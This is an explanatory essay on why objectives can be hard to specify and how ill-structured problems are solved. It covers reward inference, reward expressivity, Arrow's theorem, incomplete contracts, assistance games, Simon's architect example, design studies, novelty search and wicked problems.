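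The host can't hedge very effectively either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever the host does, some reward function makes his loss at least half the largest possible loss. If one drink is worth 1 to the guest and the other −1, serving the wrong one loses 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one.

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the perverse coffee lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The creature of habit is about as simple as an explanation can be, because it consists of only the behaviour and a reward function of zero. The perverse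 version of a theory adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is barely more complex than the original.

The explanation that the guest is a competent tea lover is also suspiciously simple. Extended to everything she does, it implies that every act is exactly what she wanted, so if she mistakes the salt for sugar, she must like salt in her tea. A sensible explanation would allow for mistakes and have to describe them in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would include many facts like this.

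This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would not be reasonable. If psychologists found a short theory of human error, a preference for simplicity might exclude the creature of habit, but it still wouldn't exclude the coffee lover.

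People do judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from observing behaviour alone. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that human values are predictable because many of them serve other values. Someone who wants to avoid flu has a reason to value a flu vaccination, even if nobody has seen her get one. This could greatly reduce how much behaviour an observer needs to see, but it assumes that people choose means that suit their ends, which the perverse coffee lover doesn't do.

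Recent work on imperfect choosers also adds assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do. If we assume only that her average regret vanishes over time, we can learn which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. If we also assume that her choices are random in the way described above, we can bound the error in the inferred reward. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether an observer can distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one by watching their actions. For confirmation bias, the observer can do so after setting the person's rewards to zero for a while. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the observer starts with a model of the bias, whereas they allow any planner.

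### Tasks that a reward cannot express

Even if the woman can tell us what she wants, so that we don't have to infer it, it may not be possible to write it as a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no *Markov* reward can express, where a Markov reward depends only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. Such tasks exist in each of the three kinds the paper considers: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of possible sequences of events.

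*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as an example of a task that a Markov reward cannot express. A guard patrolling a circular corridor, for instance, may go clockwise or anticlockwise but must not turn back. If both patrols earn the highest possible total reward, a step in either direction is optimal at every point, so shuffling back and forth outside one door is optimal too. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. The expected reward from mixing the three is an average of what each one earns, so mixing can be optimal only if always playing rock is optimal too.

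The guard's task becomes expressible if the description of his situation includes his last step, since we can then penalise him for turning round. Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task of any of their three kinds, or correctly report that none exists.

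In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis is true. Four of their axioms are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms for expected utility. Preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous (no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another), and independent (mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better).

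The fifth axiom concerns time. Without discounting, it requires a person to be indifferent between two coin tosses such as these:

- heads, a hike and then a swim; tails, a museum visit
- heads, a hike and then a museum visit; tails, a swim

If a hike is worth 2, a swim 3 and a museum visit 4, both tosses have an expected value of 4.5. Someone who enjoys a swim far more after a hot hike will prefer the first toss and violate the axiom. We could fix this by recording whether she is hot when she starts to swim, as we recorded the guard's last step. With discounting, the odds in the axiom change to allow for the delay.

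Incomplete preferences are harder to accommodate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable options. The graduate who has no view on how research and vaccination compare therefore cannot capture her preferences in a single reward function, however well she remembers her past.

### Combining several people's objectives

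A government or a club has to serve many people, each of whom may have a clear objective. Suppose three friends are choosing one drink to serve at a party:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
| Ben | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
| Cleo | Cocoa | Tea | Coffee |

Two of the three friends prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to cocoa, and two prefer cocoa to tea. Majority voting between pairs therefore produces a cycle, even though each friend's own ranking is consistent.

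The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. Arrow considered rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. No such rule satisfies all three of these conditions:

1. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
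2. How the group ranks *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* and *y*.
3. Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Points systems satisfy the first and third conditions but fail the second. Suppose each person's first choice gets 2 points and their second choice gets 1. If three people rank tea, coffee, cocoa and two rank coffee, cocoa, tea, then coffee beats tea by 7 points to 6. If the two who ranked coffee first then move cocoa to the bottom, tea rises to 8 points and wins, though nobody has changed how they rank tea against coffee.

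Arrow's theorem rules out a general rule that uses only rankings. It still allows majority voting when people's preferences have a suitable pattern, as when each person ranks tax rates by how close they are to that person's ideal. It also allows adding up utilities. If three people each prefer tea to coffee by 1 unit, and two others each prefer coffee to tea by 2 units, coffee wins by 4 to 3. But adding utilities requires a way to compare one person's units with another's, which rankings don't provide.

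Even with comparable units, problems arise when a choice affects who will exist. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, building on an argument by Derek Parfit, proved that three attractive principles conflict. Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 100, where zero marks a life that is only just worth living. According to the first principle, *mere addition*, adding 99 million people with a welfare of 1 each doesn't make things worse if the first million are unaffected. If the welfare of all 100 million people then changes to 2, the total rises from 199 million to 200 million and everyone is equal, so the second principle counts this change as an improvement.

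If we can rank all populations consistently, then 100 million people with a welfare of 2 are better than a million with a welfare of 100. With enough extra people, the same reasoning works for lives with welfare as close to zero as we like. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*, and the third principle is that we should avoid it.

Ng's result excludes any complete and transitive ranking of populations that respects all three principles. Adding up everyone's welfare satisfies the first two but leads to the repugnant conclusion. Using average welfare avoids that conclusion but violates mere addition, because the extra people lower the average from 100 to 1.99. Some philosophers deny that the larger population is comparable with the original one, which blocks the argument but gives up a complete ranking. A person writing an objective for decisions about future generations has to accept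 one of these drawbacks, and more data about people's welfare won't determine which one to accept.

### What the objective leaves out

A person may fail to write down all of her objective even when it is clear and a reward function can express it. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, observes that human contracts are usually incomplete, and may have to be. An incomplete contract doesn't specify what the parties should do in every contingency.

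A contract with a caterer might require lunch for 40 people by noon without mentioning the fire exit. Stacking crates in front of the exit wouldn't break any written term, but most caterers know not to do it. Customs and courts supply much of what the contract omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to such a contract, and suggest that AI researchers try to reproduce the human ability to interpret incomplete contracts using these outside rules. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, and notes that nobody could list and rate every possible output.

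An omission can be harmless, since a caterer who ignores the fire exit may never go near it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, identifies conditions under which an omission causes harm. A person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the written objective increases with some attributes but omits the others. If a machine keeps changing the world to increase the written objective until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

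For example, suppose someone has 10 units to divide between two goods, and the value to her is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split is best and is worth √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If the written objective names only the first good, maximizing that objective puts all 10 units into it, and the result is worth √10, or about 3.16, to her.

The written objective may look successful for a while. Suppose she starts with 2 units of each good and 6 units in reserve. Her value rises from 2.83 to 4.24 as the machine spends the reserve on the first good, leaving her with 8 units of the first and 2 of the second. After that, the machine can increase the first good only by taking from the second, and her value falls to 3.16. She would have been much better off if the machine had stopped when the reserve ran out, but the written objective doesn't specify when to stop.

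With square roots, the loss is limited. If she instead values the goods by the sum of their logarithms, an even split is worth 3.22, but 9.999 units of the first good and 0.001 of the second are worth −4.61. The value falls without limit as the second good approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete objective can push true value below any given level when, roughly, the other attributes can't make up for a severe enough shortage of one.

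Listing more goods in the objective may help without solving the problem. When three goods are each valued by their square root, the best split of 10 units is worth 5.48. An objective that names only two of the goods gives 4.47, and one that names only one gives 3.16. If the goods are valued by their logarithms instead, omitting even one of the three still leads to an unlimited loss.

### Treating the objective as unknown

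The main reply to these results is that a machine can treat the objective as unknown and keep learning about it, so nobody has to write down a complete objective in advance. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and treats what the person does and says as evidence.

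In the earlier example with 10 units and square roots, suppose the machine gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person values only the first good and that she values both. If it gives her *x* units of the first and *y* of the second, the expected value is √*x* + ½√*y*, which reaches its maximum of 3.54 at 8 units and 2 units. The machine therefore gives her some of the second good even before it learns anything about what she values. If it could ask her and get a reliable answer, the expected value would be the average of 3.16 and 4.47, which is 3.82, so it should ask if doing so reduces the value by less than 0.28. A machine with a fixed objective that included only the first good would have no reason to ask.

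Critics answer that somebody still has to specify the prior. Suppose the person also values a third good that none of the machine's hypotheses include. The machine's expected value then depends only on the first two goods, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies, and the machine allocates nothing to the third good. The machine also has no reason to ask about the third good, because it can't assign a probability to a possibility it doesn't represent.

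Somebody also has to specify how the person's words and actions relate to what she wants. Suppose she values both goods and says so. What the machine does next depends on how reliable it takes her answer to be:

| Assumed chance that her answer is correct | Units of the first and second good | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 3.46 |

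In the middle row, the machine learns nothing from her answer. In the bottom row, it treats her like the perverse coffee lover and does worse than if it had never asked.

The model of the person doesn't have to be perfect. In the top row, the model underestimates a woman who always answers correctly, which leaves her less than 0.01 worse off. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate certain mistakes, but that a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, or about where their actions lead, can badly distort the inferred reward.

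Suppose the woman in the tea room example is indifferent between staying at home for good, which is worth 0, and walking to the tea room, which has a reward of −1, and then staying there for good. If her discount factor is 0.99, meaning that she values a reward an hour from now at 0.99 of the same reward now, each hour in the tea room must be worth about 0.010 to her. If it is 0.98, each hour must be worth about 0.020. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore doubles the estimate of how much she likes the tea room.

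The machine could try to learn the model of the person along with her objective. But if it can observe only her behaviour, it faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, and needs some assumption about how she chooses before her behaviour can count as evidence of what she wants.

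## Solving a problem while it is still being defined

A machine in an assistance game needs a set of hypotheses about what a person wants before it can learn which one is true. An architect can design a house without starting from such a set. The client names a budget but can't say exactly what would make the house right, and nobody could list every house worth considering. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, tried to explain how architects manage this, and concluded that solving such problems requires no special kind of thinking.

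### Six conditions

Simon lists the conditions that people have proposed for a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one *problem space* can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can also represent the legal moves, and any other moves the solver might consider.
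4. One or more problem spaces can represent anything the solver can learn about the problem.
5. If solving the problem involves acting on the outside world, the problem space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this requires only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions. Simon thinks nobody can turn the list into a formal definition, because whether a problem meets the conditions depends partly on the solver. A computer may be able to complete a search that is far too long for someone with a pencil, so no fixed boundary separates well-structured and ill-structured problems.

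Proving a theorem in formal logic seems close to an ideal case, because a mechanical proof checker provides the test and the problem doesn't involve the outside world. The fourth condition is still hard to meet, because a person may find a proof by using a truth table, an analogy with another proof or other knowledge from outside the formal language.

A well-known puzzle shows how much such knowledge can help. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must try to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. Trying out arrangements could take a very long time, but the colours of the squares show that the task is impossible. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The rules for placing dominoes don't mention colour, so a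 solver who can use only those rules has a much harder problem than one who can also use ideas that occur to her along the way. Simon notes that if a well-structured problem must have all its resources defined in advance, a problem that allows such ideas is ill structured.

Chess is a fully specified problem, but it fails Simon's sixth condition. Since players can't search far enough to find the best move, they look for the one that scores highest on a rough measure of a good position. Finding that move may be a well-structured problem, but it isn't the same problem as winning. The opponent often replies unexpectedly, which gives the player a new problem to solve. Simon calls chess well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

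Simon concludes, with slight exaggeration, that the world presents only ill-structured problems, some of which people have formalised for a solver. He accepts that much of the effort goes into giving problems a structure. But he and Allen Newell had argued that solving a formalised problem is still real problem solving. Otherwise, only the first of several similar puzzles would be a problem for anyone, because the solver could reuse the formal version for the rest.

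### Designing a house

In Simon's main example, an architect designs a house without starting from a standard plan. At first she has no definite test for a good design. She can't define the space of possible houses either, since it would have to include domes, A-frames, and walls of marble, rubber or ice. Simon describes how she might proceed:

1. She begins with a few constraints from the client, such as the number of rooms and the budget.
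2. The task reminds her of other things to settle early, such as the style and the number of storeys, and of a general order in which to work.
3. She divides the house into parts. The structure consists of supports, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities consist of plumbing, heating and electrical systems.
4. When she reaches the heating, she remembers or looks up what it has to do, for example keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. She also recalls the available fuels and ways to distribute the heat.
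5. She solves this small problem, and the result reminds her of what to consider next.

By the fourth step, she has a definite test that nobody had stated when the client first asked for a house. Suppose the walls and roof have an area of 3,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. In the coldest weather, when the difference is 75 degrees, the house loses 0.1 × 3,000 × 75 = 22,500 BTU per hour. A boiler that supplies 25,000 BTU per hour passes the test, and one that supplies 20,000 fails.

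Simon's model has two main components. One is an ordinary problem solver that works on whatever is currently in the problem space. The other is a mechanism that recognises familiar features in the problem space, or in drawings and models, and retrieves relevant information from memory, which may add a constraint, a goal or a new way to generate options. When the architect suddenly thinks of a dome, the model treats this as retrieval from memory.

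Simon argues that a problem solver can use only a few pieces of information at a time, so even if it collected all the relevant information at the start, it would still have to retrieve each piece when it was needed. He finds the same pattern in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set out the general features they wanted, then specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and so on joined in turn, each group with a fairly well-structured task.

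Simon admits that this way of working has drawbacks. The architect may neglect how the parts affect one another. Suppose that after choosing the 25,000 BTU boiler, she replaces 500 square feet of wall with glass that loses heat ten times as fast. The house now loses 56,250 BTU per hour and the boiler is far too small. If she has stopped thinking about the heating, she may not notice. The finished house may pass every test she remembers at the end but fail one she applied earlier, and some tests may never occur to her. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the front of the house will produce a different design from one who starts with the floor plan.

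Good training reduces these drawbacks by teaching architects to divide a house into parts that affect one another as little as possible. The navy held round-table conferences where its specialists settled their conflicts. But neither method guarantees that somebody will think of every relevant test.

Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, argues that Simon's account is circular. Simon says an ill-structured problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one, but Dorst thinks this only restates the assumption that people can solve only well-structured problems. Two architects with different memories will interpret the same request differently, and each new interpretation builds on earlier ones. A theory of design would therefore have to describe the architect as well as the problem. Dorst also points out that two kinds of problem can differ even if the boundary between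 them is vague.

The objection is fair about the conversion. Simon's model shows how a solver can make progress without a complete specification, but it leaves open which constraints she will retrieve, and these largely determine which house she designs.

### Good enough

An architect who can't list all the possible houses can't show that hers is the best. Simon's alternative is *satisficing*, which Visser (2006), in *Designing as Construction of Representations*, describes as accepting a good enough solution instead of calculating the best one. A satisficer sets a minimum standard, considers options as she finds them and takes the first that meets it. She may raise the standard if good options prove common, or lower it if they are rare.

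Suppose someone selling a house decides to accept the first offer of at least $180,000. If offers of $170,000, $185,000 and $195,000 would come in that order, she takes the second and never hears the third. In a different order, she might have sold for $195,000. She can follow this rule without knowing what the best offer would be, but if she aimed to get within a fixed distance of the best offer, she would need some idea of how high it would be.

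Sometimes a level of this kind is itself optimal. Suppose the seller knows that each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 to $200,000, that one arrives each week, and that waiting a week costs her $2,000. If she has an offer of *x* thousand dollars, one more offer would improve on it by an average of

(200 − *x*)² / 200

thousand dollars. This equals the cost of waiting when *x* = 180, so $180,000 is the best level to set. A seller who knows neither the range of offers nor the cost of waiting can still set a level of $180,000, but she can't justify it by this calculation. An architect is usually in a similar position, with the further difficulty that her idea of a good house may change as she works.

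### Meno's question

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma. People don't need to look for what they already know, and they can't look for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

Socrates answers that the soul already has the knowledge and only needs to recollect it. To demonstrate this, he asks an enslaved boy to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which gives an area of 16 square feet instead of 8. Then he tries sides of three feet, which gives 9. With help from Socrates, he sees that the diagonal of the original square is the side of the square they want.

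The philosopher Michael Polanyi drew a different conclusion in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He argued that if all knowledge could be clearly stated, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. Since scientists do both, they must have *tacit* knowledge, which they can't put into words. A scientist with a good problem senses that something is hidden there before she can say what it is.

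Michael Bradie criticized this argument in a short 1974 article in *Philosophy of Science*. Simon joined the discussion two years later and also rejected the argument. He replied that to look for something, we need a way to test candidates, but we don't need to have the right one already or know how to find it.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Someone who hopes to refute it is looking for an even number above 2 that is not such a sum. She can test any candidate by checking a finite list of pairs, and she can reject 28, for example, because it is 5 + 23. She can state the test clearly, although she doesn't know whether such a number exists. Similarly, the boy could reject 16 and 9 before he knew how to get 8.

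A solver who can test for success doesn't need a list of options in advance. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who starts with no approaches to a problem and must make an effort to think of each one. She can't tell whether an approach is valid, but she recognises success. If she fails, either the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

Suppose each approach has an even chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A day's work on a valid approach succeeds with probability 0.9 if the problem is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. After a solver fails for a day with approach A, the probability that A is valid falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If she then fails for a day with approach B, the probability that A is valid rises to 0.38. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem one day's failure is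 only weak evidence against an approach. Wu shows that the best plan is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, she would never return to an approach she had abandoned.

An optimal plan therefore exists even though nobody has listed the approaches. But Wu's solver knows things that real solvers may not, including how much success is worth and how likely an approach she hasn't yet thought of is to be valid.

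If the test is missing too, Simon's reply to Meno no longer applies directly. His architect begins without a definite test and acquires tests as she works. She can reject houses that fail the tests she has so far, but a house that passes them may still not be what the client was looking for. The client may be able to choose between two sketches, and the architect can use these choices to improve the design, but neither of them can tell from the choices when to stop.

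A client may also see a sketch and say that it is exactly what she wanted, although she could never have described it. She may have a test that she can apply but not state, which is close to Polanyi's tacit knowledge. Simon's reply shows that we don't always need such knowledge to look for something, but not that we never use it. Or she may have had no test, and come to want this house only when she saw the sketch. Her delight would look the same in both cases. If the sketch created the preference, Meno was right that she hadn't been looking for that house.

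### Designers at work

Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, examined what people say when they think aloud while solving problems. He compared three professional designers with two students from an earlier study by Newell and Simon. The designers worked for two to three hours each, on an automated post office, a machine for the post office, and a package for teaching people to use complicated software. The students had to replace each letter with a digit so that

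DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

is a correct sum, given that D is 5. (The solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970, which anyone can check by adding.)

| | Design | Letter puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that came from explicit deduction | 1.3% | 41% |
| Parts into which one solver divided the problem | 34 | 6 |
| Share of possible links between parts that this solver made | 7.4% | 20% |

The last two rows compare the architect with one of the students. In the student's puzzle, any column may carry a 1 into the next, so the student couldn't ignore the links between the six columns. The architect had much more freedom to decide which links to consider. Goel thinks this freedom is why design problems can have so many parts and still be manageable. The freedom also makes it easier to overlook an interaction, such as the one between the glass and the boiler.

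The designers also tried to change the problem to suit what they knew. Goel notes that an architect who persuades a client to renovate her old house instead of building a new one is still designing, whereas someone who changes the rules of a puzzle is no longer solving that puzzle. He adds that design problems have better and worse answers but no right or wrong ones, an idea he takes from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who called such problems *wicked*.

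The comparison involves only five people. The designers were experts and the students weren't, so the differences may not all be due to the structure of the problems. Goel also found that the individual steps in design and puzzle solving are hard to tell apart, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description. This fits Simon's claim that both use the same basic processes. Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reviewed more than 40 years of research and also supported Simon. He concluded that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but in different ways as problems become more ill structured.

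*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) shows more clearly how much designers change their problems. Nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. They thought aloud and could ask for information about topics such as materials, passengers and the client.

One designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the train's floor. When he learned that the toilets already emptied onto the track this way, he was so shocked that he decided to change them too. Another noticed that the brief asked for a litter "system" and expanded his task to include emptying the bins, but later dropped that part. Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first, and that an idea for a solution changes their view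 of the problem. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that this also happened regularly in a design team, often on its leader's initiative.

Yet all nine designers had the same main idea, which was to keep newspapers separate, and each thought it was original. They had learned that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, that passengers also left them on the luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway was thinking about recycling. All 21 students in an earlier study with the same assignment had also thought of it. The information available can therefore lead people to the same solution even when they interpret the task very differently. This may be partly due to the experiment, since the researchers had prepared the information sheets.

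Dorst later concluded from this work that we can't assume a fixed "design problem" exists at any point in the process. Even if he is right, people can share a standard for judging designs that nobody has written down. Five design teachers, who were also practising designers, independently scored the nine designs from 1 to 10. The average overall scores ranged from 3.4 to 7.0, and the judges agreed fairly well (agreement coefficient 0.71, where 1 would be perfect). But the judges all taught in the same faculty, and passengers or cleaners might have scored the designs differently.

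Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, used the same nine sessions to ask whether it is better to concentrate on the problem or on solutions. They counted how often each designer gathered information, identified requirements, generated ideas and so on, and sorted the designers by strategy:

| Main focus | Designers | Average overall score | Average creativity score |
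|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Generating solutions | 3 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Using their own prior knowledge | 2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Gathering information | 1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Kruger and Cross think that focusing on the problem tended to give the best balance of quality and creativity. The evidence is weak because there were so few designers. The overall scores of the three who focused on solutions ranged from 3.4 to 6.6, a much larger difference than any between the group averages.

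### Searching without the goal

The designers tried to get closer to a good solution, but Lehman and Stanley (2011) found in *Abandoning Objectives* that it can be better not to try. Their example of how trying can fail is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

In their main experiment, a computer evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. It tried many networks, selected those with the highest scores and made altered copies of them. In one version, the score depended on how close the robot finished to the goal. In the other, called *novelty search*, it depended on how far the robot finished from where other robots had finished, measured as the average squared distance to a fixed number of the nearest earlier finishing points. With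 two such points, 1 and 3 units away, the score is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If they are 10 and 12 units away, it is 122.

The harder maze had dead ends that brought the robot close to the goal but did not lead to it. To reach the goal, a robot first had to move away from it, which the first scoring method penalised. Lehman and Stanley also tested random selection:

| | Scored by closeness to the goal | Scored by novelty | Selected at random |
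|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, about a third of the 56,334 needed by search that rewarded getting closer to the goal. In a separate experiment, novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those selected for walking far.

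The last row shows a limit of novelty search. With two outer walls missing, robots could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. The walls had limited the ways to be novel. Lehman and Stanley also chose to define novelty by where a robot finished, which suits a task of reaching a place. So although novelty search ignores the goal when it selects robots, the people who set it up still need some idea of which differences matter.

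The computer also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal, so that the search could stop when one did. This fits Simon's reply to Meno, since a test for the solution was enough even though it didn't guide the search. Novelty search doesn't help someone who has no such test, because it would produce a wide variety of robots without identifying any of them as the answer.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful it becomes as a guide to the next step. The maze experiments support this for one kind of task, but the mazes were designed to contain misleading dead ends. There is less reason to ignore an objective when each step towards it helps.

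Later methods, called *quality diversity* methods, look for many different kinds of solution and keep the best example of each. Antoine Cully and colleagues used one in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) to build a large collection of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it tried promising gaits from the collection and in less than two minutes found one that worked. The researchers didn't have to specify in advance how the robot would be damaged, but they did have to specify that walking fast was good.

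### Noticing that something is missing

Architects know that a brief is incomplete, but people solving other problems may not notice that anything is missing. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble gave 97 primary school pupils this problem: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? Of the 97, 76 calculated an answer from the two numbers, which add up to 36, a plausible age for a captain.

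The pupils may have answered out of trust rather than foolishness, since almost every school problem has an answer that uses the numbers provided. The French educationalist Guy Brousseau called such unspoken expectations between teachers and pupils the *didactic contract*. A pupil who relies on it fills in what the problem leaves unspecified with an assumption that is usually correct.

When the same question appeared on a Chinese school test in 2018, one person online worked out the weight of the animals and argued that a captain needed several years' experience to carry so much cargo, and so must be at least 28. If that is right, outside knowledge rules out some completions of the problem but still doesn't determine the captain's age.

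Language models can make a similar mistake. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Chenrui Fan and colleagues removed necessary information from mathematical problems. Models trained to reason at length often wrote much longer answers to these problems than to complete ones, without concluding that something was missing. Models without this training pointed out the gap more often and gave shorter answers.

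Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions were underspecified, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these results may not apply to current ones.

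A solver who notices a gap in a problem also has to work out what would fill it. *QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, gives a language model problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact, and the model has to choose which question to ask. The best models did well on simple school mathematics, but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve the complete version of a problem often failed to identify the missing fact.

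Experience can help with this. The professional designers in Dorst and Cross's study worked through a fairly standard set of questions, such as how much the client could invest and what the company could make, and compared the answers with what they expected. The students in the earlier study didn't check in this way, and tried to absorb all the information before organising it. A designer who routinely asks about the budget will notice when a brief doesn't mention one. But standard questions come from past projects, so they are less likely to reveal a kind of gap the designer has never met.

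## Problems with no agreed test for an answer

An architect's client can look at a sketch and say whether she likes it, but when a city plans a motorway, thousands of people have a right to judge the plan and nobody can give a verdict for them all. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called such problems *wicked*, meaning tricky or malignant. They contrasted them with *tame* problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, where it is clear what the task is and whether someone has completed it. In their view, nearly all questions of public policy are wicked, and it makes no sense to talk about optimal solutions to them "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

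### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, four of which bear most directly on whether a best answer can exist. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and trying one out always has consequences.

Rittel and Webber's example of a problem without a definitive formulation is poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may be a weak economy, poor health, or a lack of skills among workers, in which case the planner has to look at schools. Each diagnosis suggests a remedy, and each remedy requires different information. A planner who wanted to collect all the information first would therefore need a list of every conceivable solution. They conclude that finding the problem is the same thing as finding the solution.

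That is too strong. Researchers found the gene that causes Huntington's disease in 1993, but finding it didn't provide a cure. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked. Still, "reduce poverty" does leave something open. Suppose a policy changes the incomes of five households, in thousands, as follows:

| | Incomes | Households below 10 | Households below 60% of the middle income |
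|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8, 12, 20, 30, 50 | 1 | 1 |
| After | 11, 14, 30, 45, 80 | 0 | 2 |

A policy can end poverty by a fixed standard while doubling it by a relative one. Whether such a policy reduces poverty is underdetermined, and more data about incomes won't settle which standard to use.

The lack of a stopping rule is less distinctive. According to Rittel and Webber, a planner can always do better, and stops only because she runs out of time, money or patience. But a company planning its delivery rounds may stop for the same reasons, even though a shortest route exists. Someone selling a house can even calculate when to stop waiting for offers, if she knows the range of offers and the cost of waiting. The planner is worse off than the seller mainly because she can't estimate how much another year's work would improve her plan.

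Ordinary decisions, like wicked problems, have answers that are good or bad rather than true or false. The traveller's decision table, for example, ranks the bus above walking. The serious difficulty with wicked problems is that many people are entitled to judge a policy, they use different standards, and nobody has the power to set rules that settle the matter. A motorway might save 20,000 drivers ten minutes a day and keep 500 households awake at night. Engineers can measure the minutes and the noise, but the measurements don't determine how to weigh one against the other.

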